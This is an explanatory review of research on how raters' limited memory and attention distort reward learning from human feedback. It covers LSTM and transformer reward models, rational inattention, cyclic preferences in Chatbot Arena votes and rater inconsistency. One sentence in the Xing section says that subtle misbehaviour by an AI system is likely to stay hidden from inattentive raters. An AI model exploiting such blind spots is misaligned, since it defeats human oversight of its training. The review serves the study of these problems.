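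A model can predict labels well and still infer the wrong rewards. Early and colleagues also tried an LSTM that produced a total only at the end, and worked out each step's reward by subtracting successive predictions. In Timer, it predicted totals far better than the baseline did, with an error of 3.2, but its step rewards had an error of 101.8, compared with 0.2 for the baseline. A designer using labels from real raters could easily miss such a failure, because real data contain no true step rewards to check against.

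The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards. Each agent received the network's hidden state as an extra observation so that it would know, for example, whether it had a key. Agents that had the true reward but no hidden state did poorly. Agents trained with the best network came closest to matching those trained with the true reward and the true hidden state, and outperformed them in Timer and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, only agents trained with this network reliably learned to hover. The researchers think the learned hidden state was easier for the agents to use than the true one, and that some errors in the learned reward may have helped.

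The hidden states were also fairly easy to interpret. In Key, the network's two numbers separated recordings with the key from those without it, and in Charger they tracked the charge level. If h represented a rater's psychology, plotting it could show what the rater keeps track of, but nobody has the rater's true memory state to compare it with.

All the labels came from synthetic oracles, programs that compute the exact total reward. The researchers generated 5,000 labelled recordings for each navigation task, which would take people a long time to score. They acknowledge that human labels would be scarcer and noisier, and would more likely be comparisons than exact totals. To test the effect of noise, they swapped labels between recordings in the four navigation tasks. On nearly every measure, the network with memory outperformed the baseline trained on clean labels until the noise level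 reached at least 0.3, where 0.5 means that half the labels have been swapped. This suggests that the network can tolerate some careless mistakes, but random swaps don't imitate a forgetful rater, whose mistakes are all biased in the same direction.

### Tests on human labels

A year later, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, trained a Markovian reward model, an LSTM like that of Early and colleagues, and their own model on the same set of real people's preferences between short recordings. They then used each model to train agents and compared how well the agents did on the task.

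| Tasks | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Handling objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The averages suggest a modest benefit from the LSTM's memory, but the LSTM beat the Markovian model on only six of the twelve tasks. In both the maze group and the hopping and walking group, it would have been behind without one task in each group. Results also varied a lot between runs. On the hopping task that gave the LSTM its lead, its average score was 58, with a standard deviation of 41.

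Preference Transformer beat the Markovian model on ten of the twelve tasks. It changes two of that model's assumptions at once. The reward for a step can depend on all the steps before it, and each step has an importance weight that depends on the whole recording, including later steps. The weights add up to one, so the recording's score is a weighted average of the step rewards. Unlike the myopic rater's weights, these can be large for a striking moment wherever it occurs. Kim and colleagues included the weights because people are sensitive to remarkable moments, a claim for which they cite Kahneman.

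This is decent evidence that a more flexible reward model helps with human labels, but it doesn't show that the raters had small memories. A transformer has direct access to every step of its input and carries no state forward, which is why Early and colleagues chose LSTMs instead. The comparison also changes both the type of network and the assumptions about the rater, so part of the improvement may come from a network that is easier to train. And the scores measure success at a task that the benchmark's designers defined. If raters' preferences differed from that definition, a more accurate model of the raters could produce a lower score.

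*PrefMMT* (2024) builds on the transformer approach and models how states and actions influence each other. It scores a recording by adding up history-dependent rewards. When it trains an agent, it computes the current reward from a sliding window of recent steps, as Preference Transformer does. The designer sets the window's length, so that length isn't evidence of how much a rater remembers.

*PrefMoE* (2026) accepts that human preferences often depend on the past, but criticises models built on this idea for fitting a single reward function, as if all the labels came from one consistent source. It uses several specialised components to represent different ways of judging. Raters may also differ in what they remember. If one mostly remembers the start of a recording and another mostly remembers the end, a single model may fit a compromise that describes neither.

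### Feedback before the end

All these methods learn from one verdict on a whole recording. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) studied what changes when a rater also gives feedback along the way. In its example, a person reads a language model's answer, and their internal state might be amusement, frustration or confidence that the text is heading towards a coherent response. An internal-state generator gives the probability of each internal state, based on everything that has happened so far, including earlier internal states. The reward at each step depends on the situation, the action and the internal state. The learner never sees that reward, only feedback based on it, such as a yes or no, at p of the H steps. In the usual arrangement, p is 1 and the feedback comes at the last step.

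The generator can use the full history, so the framework covers raters with perfect memories as well as forgetful ones. For their main results, the researchers assume that the visible history fully determines the rater's internal state. That state can therefore include annoyance caused by the third paragraph, but not a bad mood from before the rater started reading.

One way to learn from such a rater is to treat the whole history as the current situation. This makes the reward Markovian again, but there are too many histories to learn about each one separately. With 10 situations and 4 actions, there are 40 possibilities per step and about 10³² histories over 20 steps. The learner would almost never see the same history twice, and nothing it learned about one would carry over to another.

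Kausik and colleagues avoid part of this problem by modelling the rater separately from the world. A robot's next position depends only on its current position and action, even if the rater's opinion depends on everything that has happened so far. Their algorithms therefore learn how the world works from individual states and actions, and use the history only to learn the reward. As a result, the number of attempts needed to learn how the world works does not grow exponentially with the length of the task. The number needed to learn the reward depends on how many different reward functions the designer considers possible, and can still be enormous.

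The trained agent needs a memory too. In one of the paper's proofs, an agent earns a reward of 1 if it takes one action until a light first comes on, and another action from then on. The light is on at random half the time. An agent that remembers whether the light has ever been on can succeed every time, but one that sees only the time and whether the light is on now earns at most 0.75 on average, however much feedback it gets.

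Kausik and colleagues use a combination lock to show the value of intermediate feedback. The lock clicks at a digit only if that digit and all the earlier ones are correct, and sometimes the click is too faint to hear. Suppose there are five digits with ten options each. If feedback comes only at the end, the learner has to search among 100,000 combinations, and the researchers prove that no algorithm can avoid needing a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of digits. With feedback at every digit, the learner can find the digits one at a time. If every click is audible, this takes at most 50 attempts. If half of the clicks are too faint, trying each option seven times reduces the chance of missing a correct digit to less than 1% and raises the maximum to 350 attempts.

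Not every algorithm benefits from the extra feedback. The researchers' guarantees for algorithms that learn the world and the reward separately remain exponential on the lock, because those algorithms estimate the reward at each digit without using what they learned about earlier digits. The GOLF algorithm, which estimates the long-term value of each action given the history, avoids this problem by linking each step to the next. In practice, the researchers recommend using one network for all steps rather than one per step.

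Besides the position of the current digit, a person doing the clicking has to remember only whether there has been a mistake so far, which takes two memory states. So a rater with a small memory can still be extremely hard to learn from if they give a verdict only at the end. The lock is an extreme case because one wrong digit makes everything after it worthless. An essay with one bad paragraph usually still gets some credit, so a verdict at the end gives more information.

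The lock's clicks are also never wrong, though some are inaudible. But a rater who had forgotten an early mistake might click at a later digit anyway and mislead the learner. Early feedback helps prevent this if the rater gives it before the memory fades. For recording C, the rater whose memory halves at each step would report 4, 2, 1 and 1.5 if asked after every step. A designer who knew about the halving could subtract half of the previous report from each one and recover the true rewards of 4, 0, 0 and 1. If they had only the final report of 1.5, they couldn't distinguish C from a recording whose only reward was 1.5 at the last step.

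## How does limited attention change a single comparison?

Raters can also be inattentive, so part of an item never reaches their memory. In models of rational inattention, this is a sensible decision. A person reads until reading more isn't worth the effort, then chooses an item.

The economist Christopher Sims introduced the theory of rational inattention in papers from 1998 and 2003. In the 2003 paper, people have a fixed capacity for information. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, replaced that limit with a penalty that grows with the amount of information people take in. They also worked out what this implies for choosing from a short list, as a rater does when comparing two responses.

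### Paying for information

In this model, people incur a penalty for each unit of uncertainty they remove. The model measures uncertainty as entropy, the sum of −p log p over the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. If two responses are equally likely to be the better one, the entropy is 0.693. A rater who becomes 90% sure reduces it to 0.325 and incurs a penalty of 0.368λ, where λ is the penalty per unit. Matějka and McKay justify this penalty by noting that it is proportional to the average number of yes-or-no questions a person would have to ask to learn as much, if they could choose the questions freely.

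They then derived the best strategy. For two options with true values v_A and v_B, it gives

log odds of choosing A = log(p_A / p_B) + (v_A − v_B) / λ,

where p_A and p_B are the overall rates at which the person chooses each option, averaged over all the values the options might have had.

If the two options look alike beforehand, p_A equals p_B and the first term disappears, leaving the Bradley–Terry model with every difference divided by λ. If λ is 2, for example, a rater picks a response that is better by 1 only 62% of the time, instead of 73% when λ is 1. So inattention only changes the scale of the usual human model, provided that λ is the same for every comparison and the rater has no expectations about which response will be better.

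Expectations affect which response a rater chooses. Suppose a rater has learned that the longer of two responses is better 70% of the time, the gap is always 1, and λ is 1. By the formula, the rater does best by choosing the longer response 93% of the time. When the shorter response is better, the rater still chooses the longer one 84% of the time. If λ falls to 0.5, that 84% drops to 30%. If the longer response were better 74% of the time and λ were still 1, the rater would do best not to read at all. Although the rater is following the best strategy, a reward model trained on the labels without accounting for that strategy would learn a strong bias towards length.

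A penalty on attention and a fixed capacity make different predictions about incentives. With a penalty of size λ, doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving λ, so people pay more attention when more depends on the answer. With a fixed capacity, higher stakes can change what people attend to, but not how much attention they have. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) tested the fixed version in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, using data from earlier experiments. In one of these, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and judged whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct answer earned points, each of which added one percentage point to the chance of winning a cash prize. As the reward rose from 5 to 95 points, accuracy rose from 67% to 75%. The researchers found strong evidence against a fixed capacity in tasks that involved judging colours, recognising shapes and counting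 balls, but not in one that involved judging angles. The penalty version therefore seems to fit most of these tasks better, although the gain in accuracy in the ball task was small for such a large increase in reward. None of the tasks involved judging long texts.

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, point out that the entropy cost makes all states of the world equally easy to tell apart, which experiments contradict. Telling 49 red balls from 51 would take no more effort than telling 10 from 90, and a rater could spot a wrong digit in a table as easily as a page of gibberish. The logistic shape of the formula also depends on this cost. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that, for given prior beliefs, other information costs can produce any model in a broad family where people choose by value plus random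 noise. The general idea that attention sets the slope and expectations add a default is therefore better supported than the exact equation.

### Attention that varies between comparisons

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, a single-author preprint from July, brings this idea into reward learning. The paper describes each comparison with one equation:

log odds of choosing A = η + βΔ.

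The true difference, Δ, is the target reward of A minus that of B. The attention multiplier, β, is nonnegative and scales how strongly Δ affects the label. The default term, η, covers any tendency to pick A regardless of Δ, for instance because of its position or format. Both β and η can vary between comparisons.

The equation resembles the formula from rational inattention, with β in place of 1/λ. But the theory's formula gives the probability of a choice in one state of the evidence, and it doesn't fix the probability averaged over all the states a rater might face. The formula also fails if the rater knows the difference between the responses in advance, because they would then pick the better one every time. Xing therefore presents the equation as a reduced form, a simple description that the theory motivates but doesn't imply. Xing also assumes that β varies between pairs of responses.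 The theory takes the price of information, λ, as given and doesn't explain why it would be higher for one pair than for another. The assumption is reasonable, given the evidence that some things are harder to tell apart than others, but most of the paper's warnings depend on how large the variation is.

If β varies, labels can split almost evenly either because the responses are close or because the difference between them is hidden, and Xing separates these two cases. Suppose two answers to a medical question differ slightly in tone, with a true difference of 0.1 and a β of 1. Two others differ by 2 because one of them recommends a dangerous dose, but raters would have to look up the drug to notice, so β is only 0.05. In both cases βΔ is 0.1, and raters pick the better answer 52.5% of the time. A designer who fits Bradley–Terry would infer a difference of 0.1 for both pairs, so training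 would discourage the dangerous dose about as much as the slightly worse tone. Xing considers hidden differences more dangerous because subtle misbehaviour by an AI system is likely to be hidden in this way.

Xing's equation represents attention and has no memory state, but it can still describe a forgetful rater's label. The three-state rater who watched recordings A and B picked A 88% of the time, which is log odds of +2, although the true difference was −2. Since β can't be negative, the default has to account for the reversal, and η must be at least 2. This default comes from the order of good and bad steps in those two recordings, not from the side of the screen or the format. A designer who thinks of η as a fixed habit would miss that it would be different for another pair.

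### When no set of scores fits the labels

Under Bradley–Terry, the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A are r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), which add up to zero. Xing proves that some set of scores reproduces the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared pairs.

When β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the labels pass this test because the scores are the target rewards multiplied by β. When β differs between pairs, the labels generally fail. Labels can also pass when the scores are wrong. Suppose β is 1, a short correct answer has a target reward of 1, a long wrong one has 0, and raters favour the long format by 1.5. If each format adds the same amount wherever it appears, the log odds still add up to zero around every cycle. The fitted scores then put the long wrong answer 0.5 above the short correct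 one, with no sign of a poor fit.

Xing gives an example where the fit ranks three responses in the wrong order even though raters favour the better response in every pair. The responses, A, B and C, have target rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and a small positive number ε sets the overall level of attention.

| Pair | True difference | β | Log odds | Choices when ε = 0.1 | Choices predicted by the fit |
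|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 52.5% | 56.6% |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 62.2% | 58.3% |

Going from A to B to C and back to A gives ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no set of scores fits exactly. The best fit is a compromise. When log odds are small, fitting Bradley–Terry comes to the same thing as minimising squared errors. With C's score fixed at 0, A's score at x and B's at y, and equal numbers of labels for each pair, the quantity to minimise is

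(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)².

Setting its slope in each direction to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε, so x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. The fit therefore ranks B above A. The result doesn't depend on ε being tiny. When ε is 0.4 and raters prefer B to C 88% of the time, solving the exact equations gives A a score of 0.98 and B 1.11.

The reversal happens because B beats C by a visible margin while A's larger advantage over C is mostly hidden. This could happen if B and C share a layout that makes their differences easy to see and A has a different one. In the fit, the visible margin counts as a difference in quality and outweighs the direct comparison between A and B, which raters got right. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make the wrong order more certain.

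If the designer collects more than twice as many labels for A against B as for each of the other pairs, the same calculation puts A first. Dropping the comparison between A and C also puts A first, because the remaining log odds fit scores of 6ε, 5ε and 0 exactly. Dropping A against B instead leaves A at ε and B at 5ε, which is worse than using all three. The learned order therefore depends partly on which comparisons the designer asked for, and the designer can't tell from the labels which selection is right.

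### Several explanations for the same labels

A more flexible reward model wouldn't solve this, because labels alone don't separate reward, attention and defaults. If 60% of raters choose A over B, the log odds are 0.405, and all of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | η | β | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and the difference is easy to see | 0 | 1 | 0.405 |
| A is much better, but the difference is mostly hidden | 0 | 0.1 | 4.05 |
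| They are equally good, and raters lean towards A | 0.405 | 1 | 0 |
| B is better, and raters lean strongly towards A | 1.405 | 1 | −1 |

Xing proves this in general. For any combination of rewards and attention multipliers a designer proposes, some set of defaults reproduces the labels perfectly, so even unlimited data can't rule that combination out. A designer could start from prior beliefs about which rewards are plausible, but any preference among the equivalent explanations would then come from those beliefs, not from the labels.

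Ruling out defaults helps a little. Any rewards that agree with the majority on every pair then fit the data, given suitable multipliers. In the three-response example, this fixes the order of the rewards but not their sizes, so 2, 1 and 0 fit, and so do 100, 1 and 0. Counting majorities would therefore rank the three responses correctly, unlike the Bradley–Terry fit. But in practice, few pairs receive enough labels for a reliable majority, and reward learning also needs the sizes. If a serious fault lowers the learned reward only slightly, correcting it may not be worth the penalty for drifting during training.

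These results assume that the designer has only the labels. Xing also looks at response times and gaze, which can contain information that the labels lack.

### How much a label is worth

Xing shows that an evenly split comparison can be uninformative, although people often regard this kind as the most informative because each label is hard to predict. If β and η are both zero, each label is a fair coin flip and reveals nothing about the reward.

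For cases in between, Xing uses Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can pin down a quantity. If the designer knows β and η, the Fisher information in one label about the true difference is

β² × q × (1 − q),

where q is the probability of choosing A. Halving β therefore cuts the information to about a quarter. A strong default also reduces it, through the other two factors. If q is 0.93, as it was overall for the rater who favoured longer responses, q × (1 − q) is 0.065, compared with 0.25 for an even split. If the designer doesn't know β and η, the labels determine only the combined quantity η + βΔ, which is why the four explanations in the table are impossible to tell apart.

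Xing turns this into a minimum number of labels. Suppose there is no default, the designer knows β, and A is either better by δ or worse by δ. To get the direction right with a probability of error of at most α, a designer needs at least

n = 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ × tanh(βδ/2))

labels, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its input when the input is small. For a 5% error, the numerator is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. If βδ is 1, the denominator is 0.462 and the minimum is about 4 labels. If βδ is 0.1, the denominator is 0.0050 and the minimum is about 324. These are lower limits, and a simple majority vote needs around 11 and 1,080 labels respectively. Either way, a tenth of the attention costs roughly a hundred times as many labels.

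On a fixed budget, giving raters twice as long for each comparison halves the number of labels, but the information per label grows with the square of β. When differences are small, the extra time yields more information in total if it raises β by more than about 41%. Rewards can also improve accuracy, as in the experiment with red and blue balls, where the largest reward raised it from 67% to 75%. By the measure in Xing's bound, each answer then carried 2.3 times as much evidence about which side was right.

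Xing extends the argument from one pair to a set of possible reward functions, including cases where the designer uses earlier labels to choose the next comparison. The total information that raters attend to still limits how well any method can do. Choosing comparisons cleverly helps only if it leads to ones where raters can see the difference.

### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

To check whether real comparisons contain such cycles, Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models and vote for the better one. The public dataset has 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties (31% of contests) and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

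The analysis splits the observed log odds into a part that a set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that no set of scores can. The cyclic share is the squared size of the cyclic part divided by the squared size of the whole, with more weight on pairs that have more votes. It is 31% in the three-response example and 4.2% in the Chatbot Arena votes.

Random variation in the votes would create some cycles even if Bradley–Terry were true, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry to the data, used it to generate 2,000 artificial sets of votes, and calculated the cyclic share of each. The share averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of the sets. Under the fitted model, the probability of a share at least as large as the real one was 0.008. A single score per model therefore doesn't fully explain these votes.

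The misfit is small, though. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise, while a yes-or-no vote can carry up to one bit. No individual cycle of three models stood out, so the evidence comes from all the cycles combined. The result held when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100, with p-values of 0.046 and 0.008. The p-value rose to 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side, and the result disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. Xing suggests that ties dilute the signal because many carry little information. That may be right, but the result depends on discarding almost a third of the contests, so it is less secure than the p-value of 0.008 suggests.

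The cycles could also arise without limited attention, because the votes pool many prompts and many people. Suppose model A met B mostly on coding questions, where A is stronger, B met C mostly on essays, where B is stronger, and C met A mostly on mathematics, where C is stronger. The pooled votes would form a cycle even if every voter had read every word. Xing acknowledges this problem, and also that the platform chose which models to pair. The test is a decent reason to doubt that one score per model is enough, but it is weak evidence about attention. It also scores whole models, whereas a reward model scores individual responses to a prompt.

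### Raters who consider only some of the options

In rational inattention, people know that every option exists but not exactly how good it is. They may ignore an option that seems unpromising. Matějka and McKay show that adding a third option can make them more likely to choose one they had been ignoring. For example, a rater might accept a safe-looking response without reading the alternative. If a third response is added that could be excellent or terrible, reading becomes worthwhile, and the rater may discover that the ignored response was better. Under Boltzmann rationality, an extra option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

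Another approach assumes that people overlook some options completely. Marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the options a person considers. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) studied what an observer can learn from the choices of someone who always picks their favourite option from this set. Without assumptions about which options the person notices, the observer can learn nothing about their preferences, since the person may have noticed only the option they chose.

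The researchers therefore required that removing an option the person overlooked doesn't change what they consider. They call a pattern of attention that meets this condition an attention filter. The condition holds for someone who looks only at the first page of search results, because removing a result from page two leaves page one unchanged. It also holds for someone who doesn't know what they are missing.

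With an attention filter, a change of choice can reveal a preference. Suppose a person chooses x from a set that includes y, but chooses something else when y is removed. They must have noticed y, because removing an unnoticed option wouldn't have changed their choice. They chose x anyway, so they prefer x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that choices in this model reveal only these preferences and those that follow by chaining them together.

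In one of their examples, a person chooses x from {x, y, z}, x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. The three pairwise choices form a cycle, so a Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of labels for each pair would give all three options the same score. The attention model allows at least two explanations. The person might rank the options z, x, y and overlook z whenever y is present. Or they might rank them x, y, z and overlook x only when choosing from {x, z}. In both cases they prefer x to y, and the choices reveal this because removing y from the full set changes the choice from x to z.

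Another of their examples shows how misleading a record of wins and losses can be. A customer visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two products. They like t best, followed by x, z and y. The shop always puts y and z in the first aisle when it has them. The boxes of x and y are too big to share an aisle, and t goes into the first aisle only if there is room left after the other products are placed. The customer never buys x when y is in stock, so y appears to be better. But when the shop has all four products they buy z, when y sells out they buy x, and when z sells out as well they buy t. The first change shows that they prefer z to y, and the second shows that they prefer x to z, so they actually prefer x to y.

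Under this model, comparisons between two responses reveal no preferences, which is a problem for reward learning that the paper doesn't discuss. If a rater picks x over y and the designer then removes y, only x remains, so the choice can't change. To learn a preference, the designer would need to show three or more responses, remove one and ask again. The Project Lily format, with four responses at a time, would allow this, but a rater who saw the same responses again might remember their first answer. The model also assumes that raters choose without random error, and its attention filter may not hold for tired readers, because if removing a long response they hadn't read leaves the screen less crowded, they may start to notice another one.

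### When the designer assumes the wrong options

A designer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this mistake using the Boltzmann framework. It starts with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot knew the shopper had noticed only one packet, it would learn nothing from the purchase, because every possible set of preferences predicts it equally well. In Xing's equation, β is zero for this pair and η is very large.

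Freedman and colleagues then simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid containing lava. Each simulated person picked the best route from a limited set, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set. The researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the person's real options. They ran 24 cases for each type of mistake.

| Did the person consider the best route? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
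|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

Negative regret means that the mistake happened to help. The median was zero for every type, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In such cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's assumed set contained only that route and several better ones, so the robot inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava, when in fact they wanted to avoid it.

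The first two rows mirror each other because, if a person would choose the same route from either of two sets, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. This doesn't help much with inattentive people, because the usual mistake is to assume that they noticed more than they did, rather than less.

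The researchers suggest that the robot err towards assuming a large set, since this makes the disastrous type less likely. But the robot in the peanut example went wrong because it assumed too large a set. In another of their simulations, people considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that they had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. This one realistic oversight led to a regret of 0.666.

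These experiments all used small artificial grids, mostly with randomly generated option sets, and the researchers say that real oversights would look different. The disastrous type can occur only when a person considered something that the designer left out. This is more likely with demonstrations, where nobody records the alternatives, than with two responses on a screen. A rater comparing responses is more likely to repeat the shopper's mistake and choose one without properly reading the other.

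## Do labels depend on what the rater saw before?

A rater who carries their memory state from one item to the next can give identical items different labels, depending on what came before. In the virtual dog experiment, feedback also depended on earlier steps, but those steps came from the same dog and were relevant to the feedback. In most rating work the previous item is unrelated to the current one, so any influence it has on the label is an error.

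In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn tested whether earlier items influence a rater's labels. If items arrive in random order, the quality of one doesn't predict the quality of the next, so a rater's consecutive labels should be unrelated after adjusting for some raters being more generous than others. In three crowdsourced datasets, they found clear evidence that consecutive labels were related. Giving one label could make a rater more or less likely to give it again, and a poor item could raise or lower the score of the next item. The datasets came from ordinary language-labelling tasks, before developers trained chatbots on preferences.

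The order in which the designer presents items determines whether such an effect matters for reward learning. Suppose a rater scores responses from 1 to 7, with an average of 4, and a good response makes the next one look slightly worse. A response that follows a 7 loses 0.3 points, and one that follows a 1 gains 0.3. In random order, these shifts average out and only add noise. But if a weak model's response always appears just before a strong model's, the strong model's score rises every time.

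### Agreement that fell over ten weeks

Other influences could build up over days or weeks, as raters tire or settle into habits. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three native-speaking students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students trained on 65 tweets, then worked through seven batches of 500, marking each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Labelling sentiment is related to preference rating.

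The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by picking labels uniformly at random. Kappa was 0.92 in the first batch and 0.60 in the last. With five labels, that means two raters agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches. Most disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral.

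One possible cause is that the raters began repeating the same label without much thought. The researchers therefore measured runs of identical labels. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was consistent for two of the raters and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly for the same two raters and from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement was falling fastest.

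Chance also produces runs, however. If a rater has no memory and the tweets come in random order, the average run is

1 / (1 − the sum of the squared shares of each label).

If each label were independent of the last, the average run of identical labels would be about 1.6 labels long with the shares in the finished dataset, and 1.85 in a batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive labels. The rise could therefore come from a different mix of tweets, or from a rater using "neutral" more readily, without any label influencing the next. Comparing each rater's runs with those in a shuffled copy of their own labels from the same batch would separate these explanations from an effect of earlier labels.

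The raters also sped up, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the largest increase in speed came while agreement was still stable, and they spent about the same time on a tweet whether or not they agreed about it. Longer tweets had only slightly lower agreement. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three raters labelled the same tweet.

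| Time between the first and last rater | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The average gap grew from less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that pressure from coursework made the raters spread out their work, since the later batches coincided with university tests and assignment deadlines.

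Agreement may have fallen because the raters stopped working together, rather than because they got tired. The tool didn't show them each other's labels, but three people who keep reaching the same tweet within a minute of each other are probably working at the same time, perhaps in the same room. If they talked about the tweets, their near-perfect early agreement came partly from conversation, and it fell later because they were working alone.

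The study has thousands of tweets but only three raters, who all had the same timetable and did the batches in the same order, so it can't show whether agreement fell because of fatigue or something else that changed between March and May. It does show that agreement can drop sharply during a project while the overall figure, 0.76 here, still counts as excellent by the usual convention, but it can't show how common this is. The researchers cite an earlier project on tweets in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá in which agreement also declined across batches, so the pattern is probably not unique to these three students, but that project didn't investigate the cause.

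### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied ratings much closer to those developers use in training. They argue that many RLHF labels don't reflect real preferences, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion or form one on the spot. They used PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100.

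Two ratings by the same person on similar prompts counted as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. In an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent.

Some of the differences in PluriHarms were justified. The 673 observations came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was worse than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The researchers therefore also used a stricter test, which counted differences of more than 30 points on prompts that meant the same thing and differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction on the others. By this test, 12%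 of the observations were inconsistent.

The most extreme rater gave 100 to one request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that the researchers considered equivalent. Raters also scored the second request 15 points lower on average. That looks like a shared response to the wording or to a real difference between the requests. The researchers may have missed such a difference, since only one of them decided which prompts were equivalent.

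PRISM also contained exact repeats, in which the same person rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 repeats with differences of 15 to 90 points. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. They judged this partly from the content, reasoning that nobody could have a strong opinion about a routine greeting. They chose these 44 because the scores differed, so they don't show how often people change their rating of an exact repeat.

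### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changes whether the majority judges a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases, and moves the average rating by more than 13 points out of 100.

The 13 points are the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. To count reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. Compared with using all raters, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The first count is about 11% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, and reaching roughly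 18.6% requires adding both counts.

The researchers also measured consistency differently, grouping prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, instead of using similar pairs. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from grouping that rater's scores at random. A low ratio counts as consistent.

Suppose one rater gives every privacy prompt 80 and every finance prompt 20. Their scores don't vary within a theme, so their ratio is 0. Another rater gives the worse half of the prompts in each theme 80 and the milder half 20, which makes their ratio about 1. The second rater counts as highly inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores next week. They may be paying closer attention to the differences between prompts.

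Raters with low ratios tended to give higher harm ratings (the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65), so a designer's choice of which raters to keep can shift the result in a particular direction. But in the researchers' statistical model, the ratio varied much more between themes than between raters, as one would expect if some themes contain a wider range of prompts. The ratio is therefore a doubtful way to identify unreliable raters, and the paper leaves open whether filtering by it would improve a reward model.

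### Why inconsistency doesn't show a memory effect

A rater with no memory can still be inconsistent. Suppose a Bradley–Terry rater picks the better response in a pair 73% of the time. If they judge the same pair twice, and the two choices are independent, they contradict themselves 39% of the time.

Memory can also make a rater look more consistent than they are. Someone who recognises an item may repeat their earlier answer without judging it again. A three-state rater who carries over their state will give a repeated item the same label whenever the items before it leave them in the same state both times. A low rate of contradiction therefore doesn't rule out an effect of earlier items.

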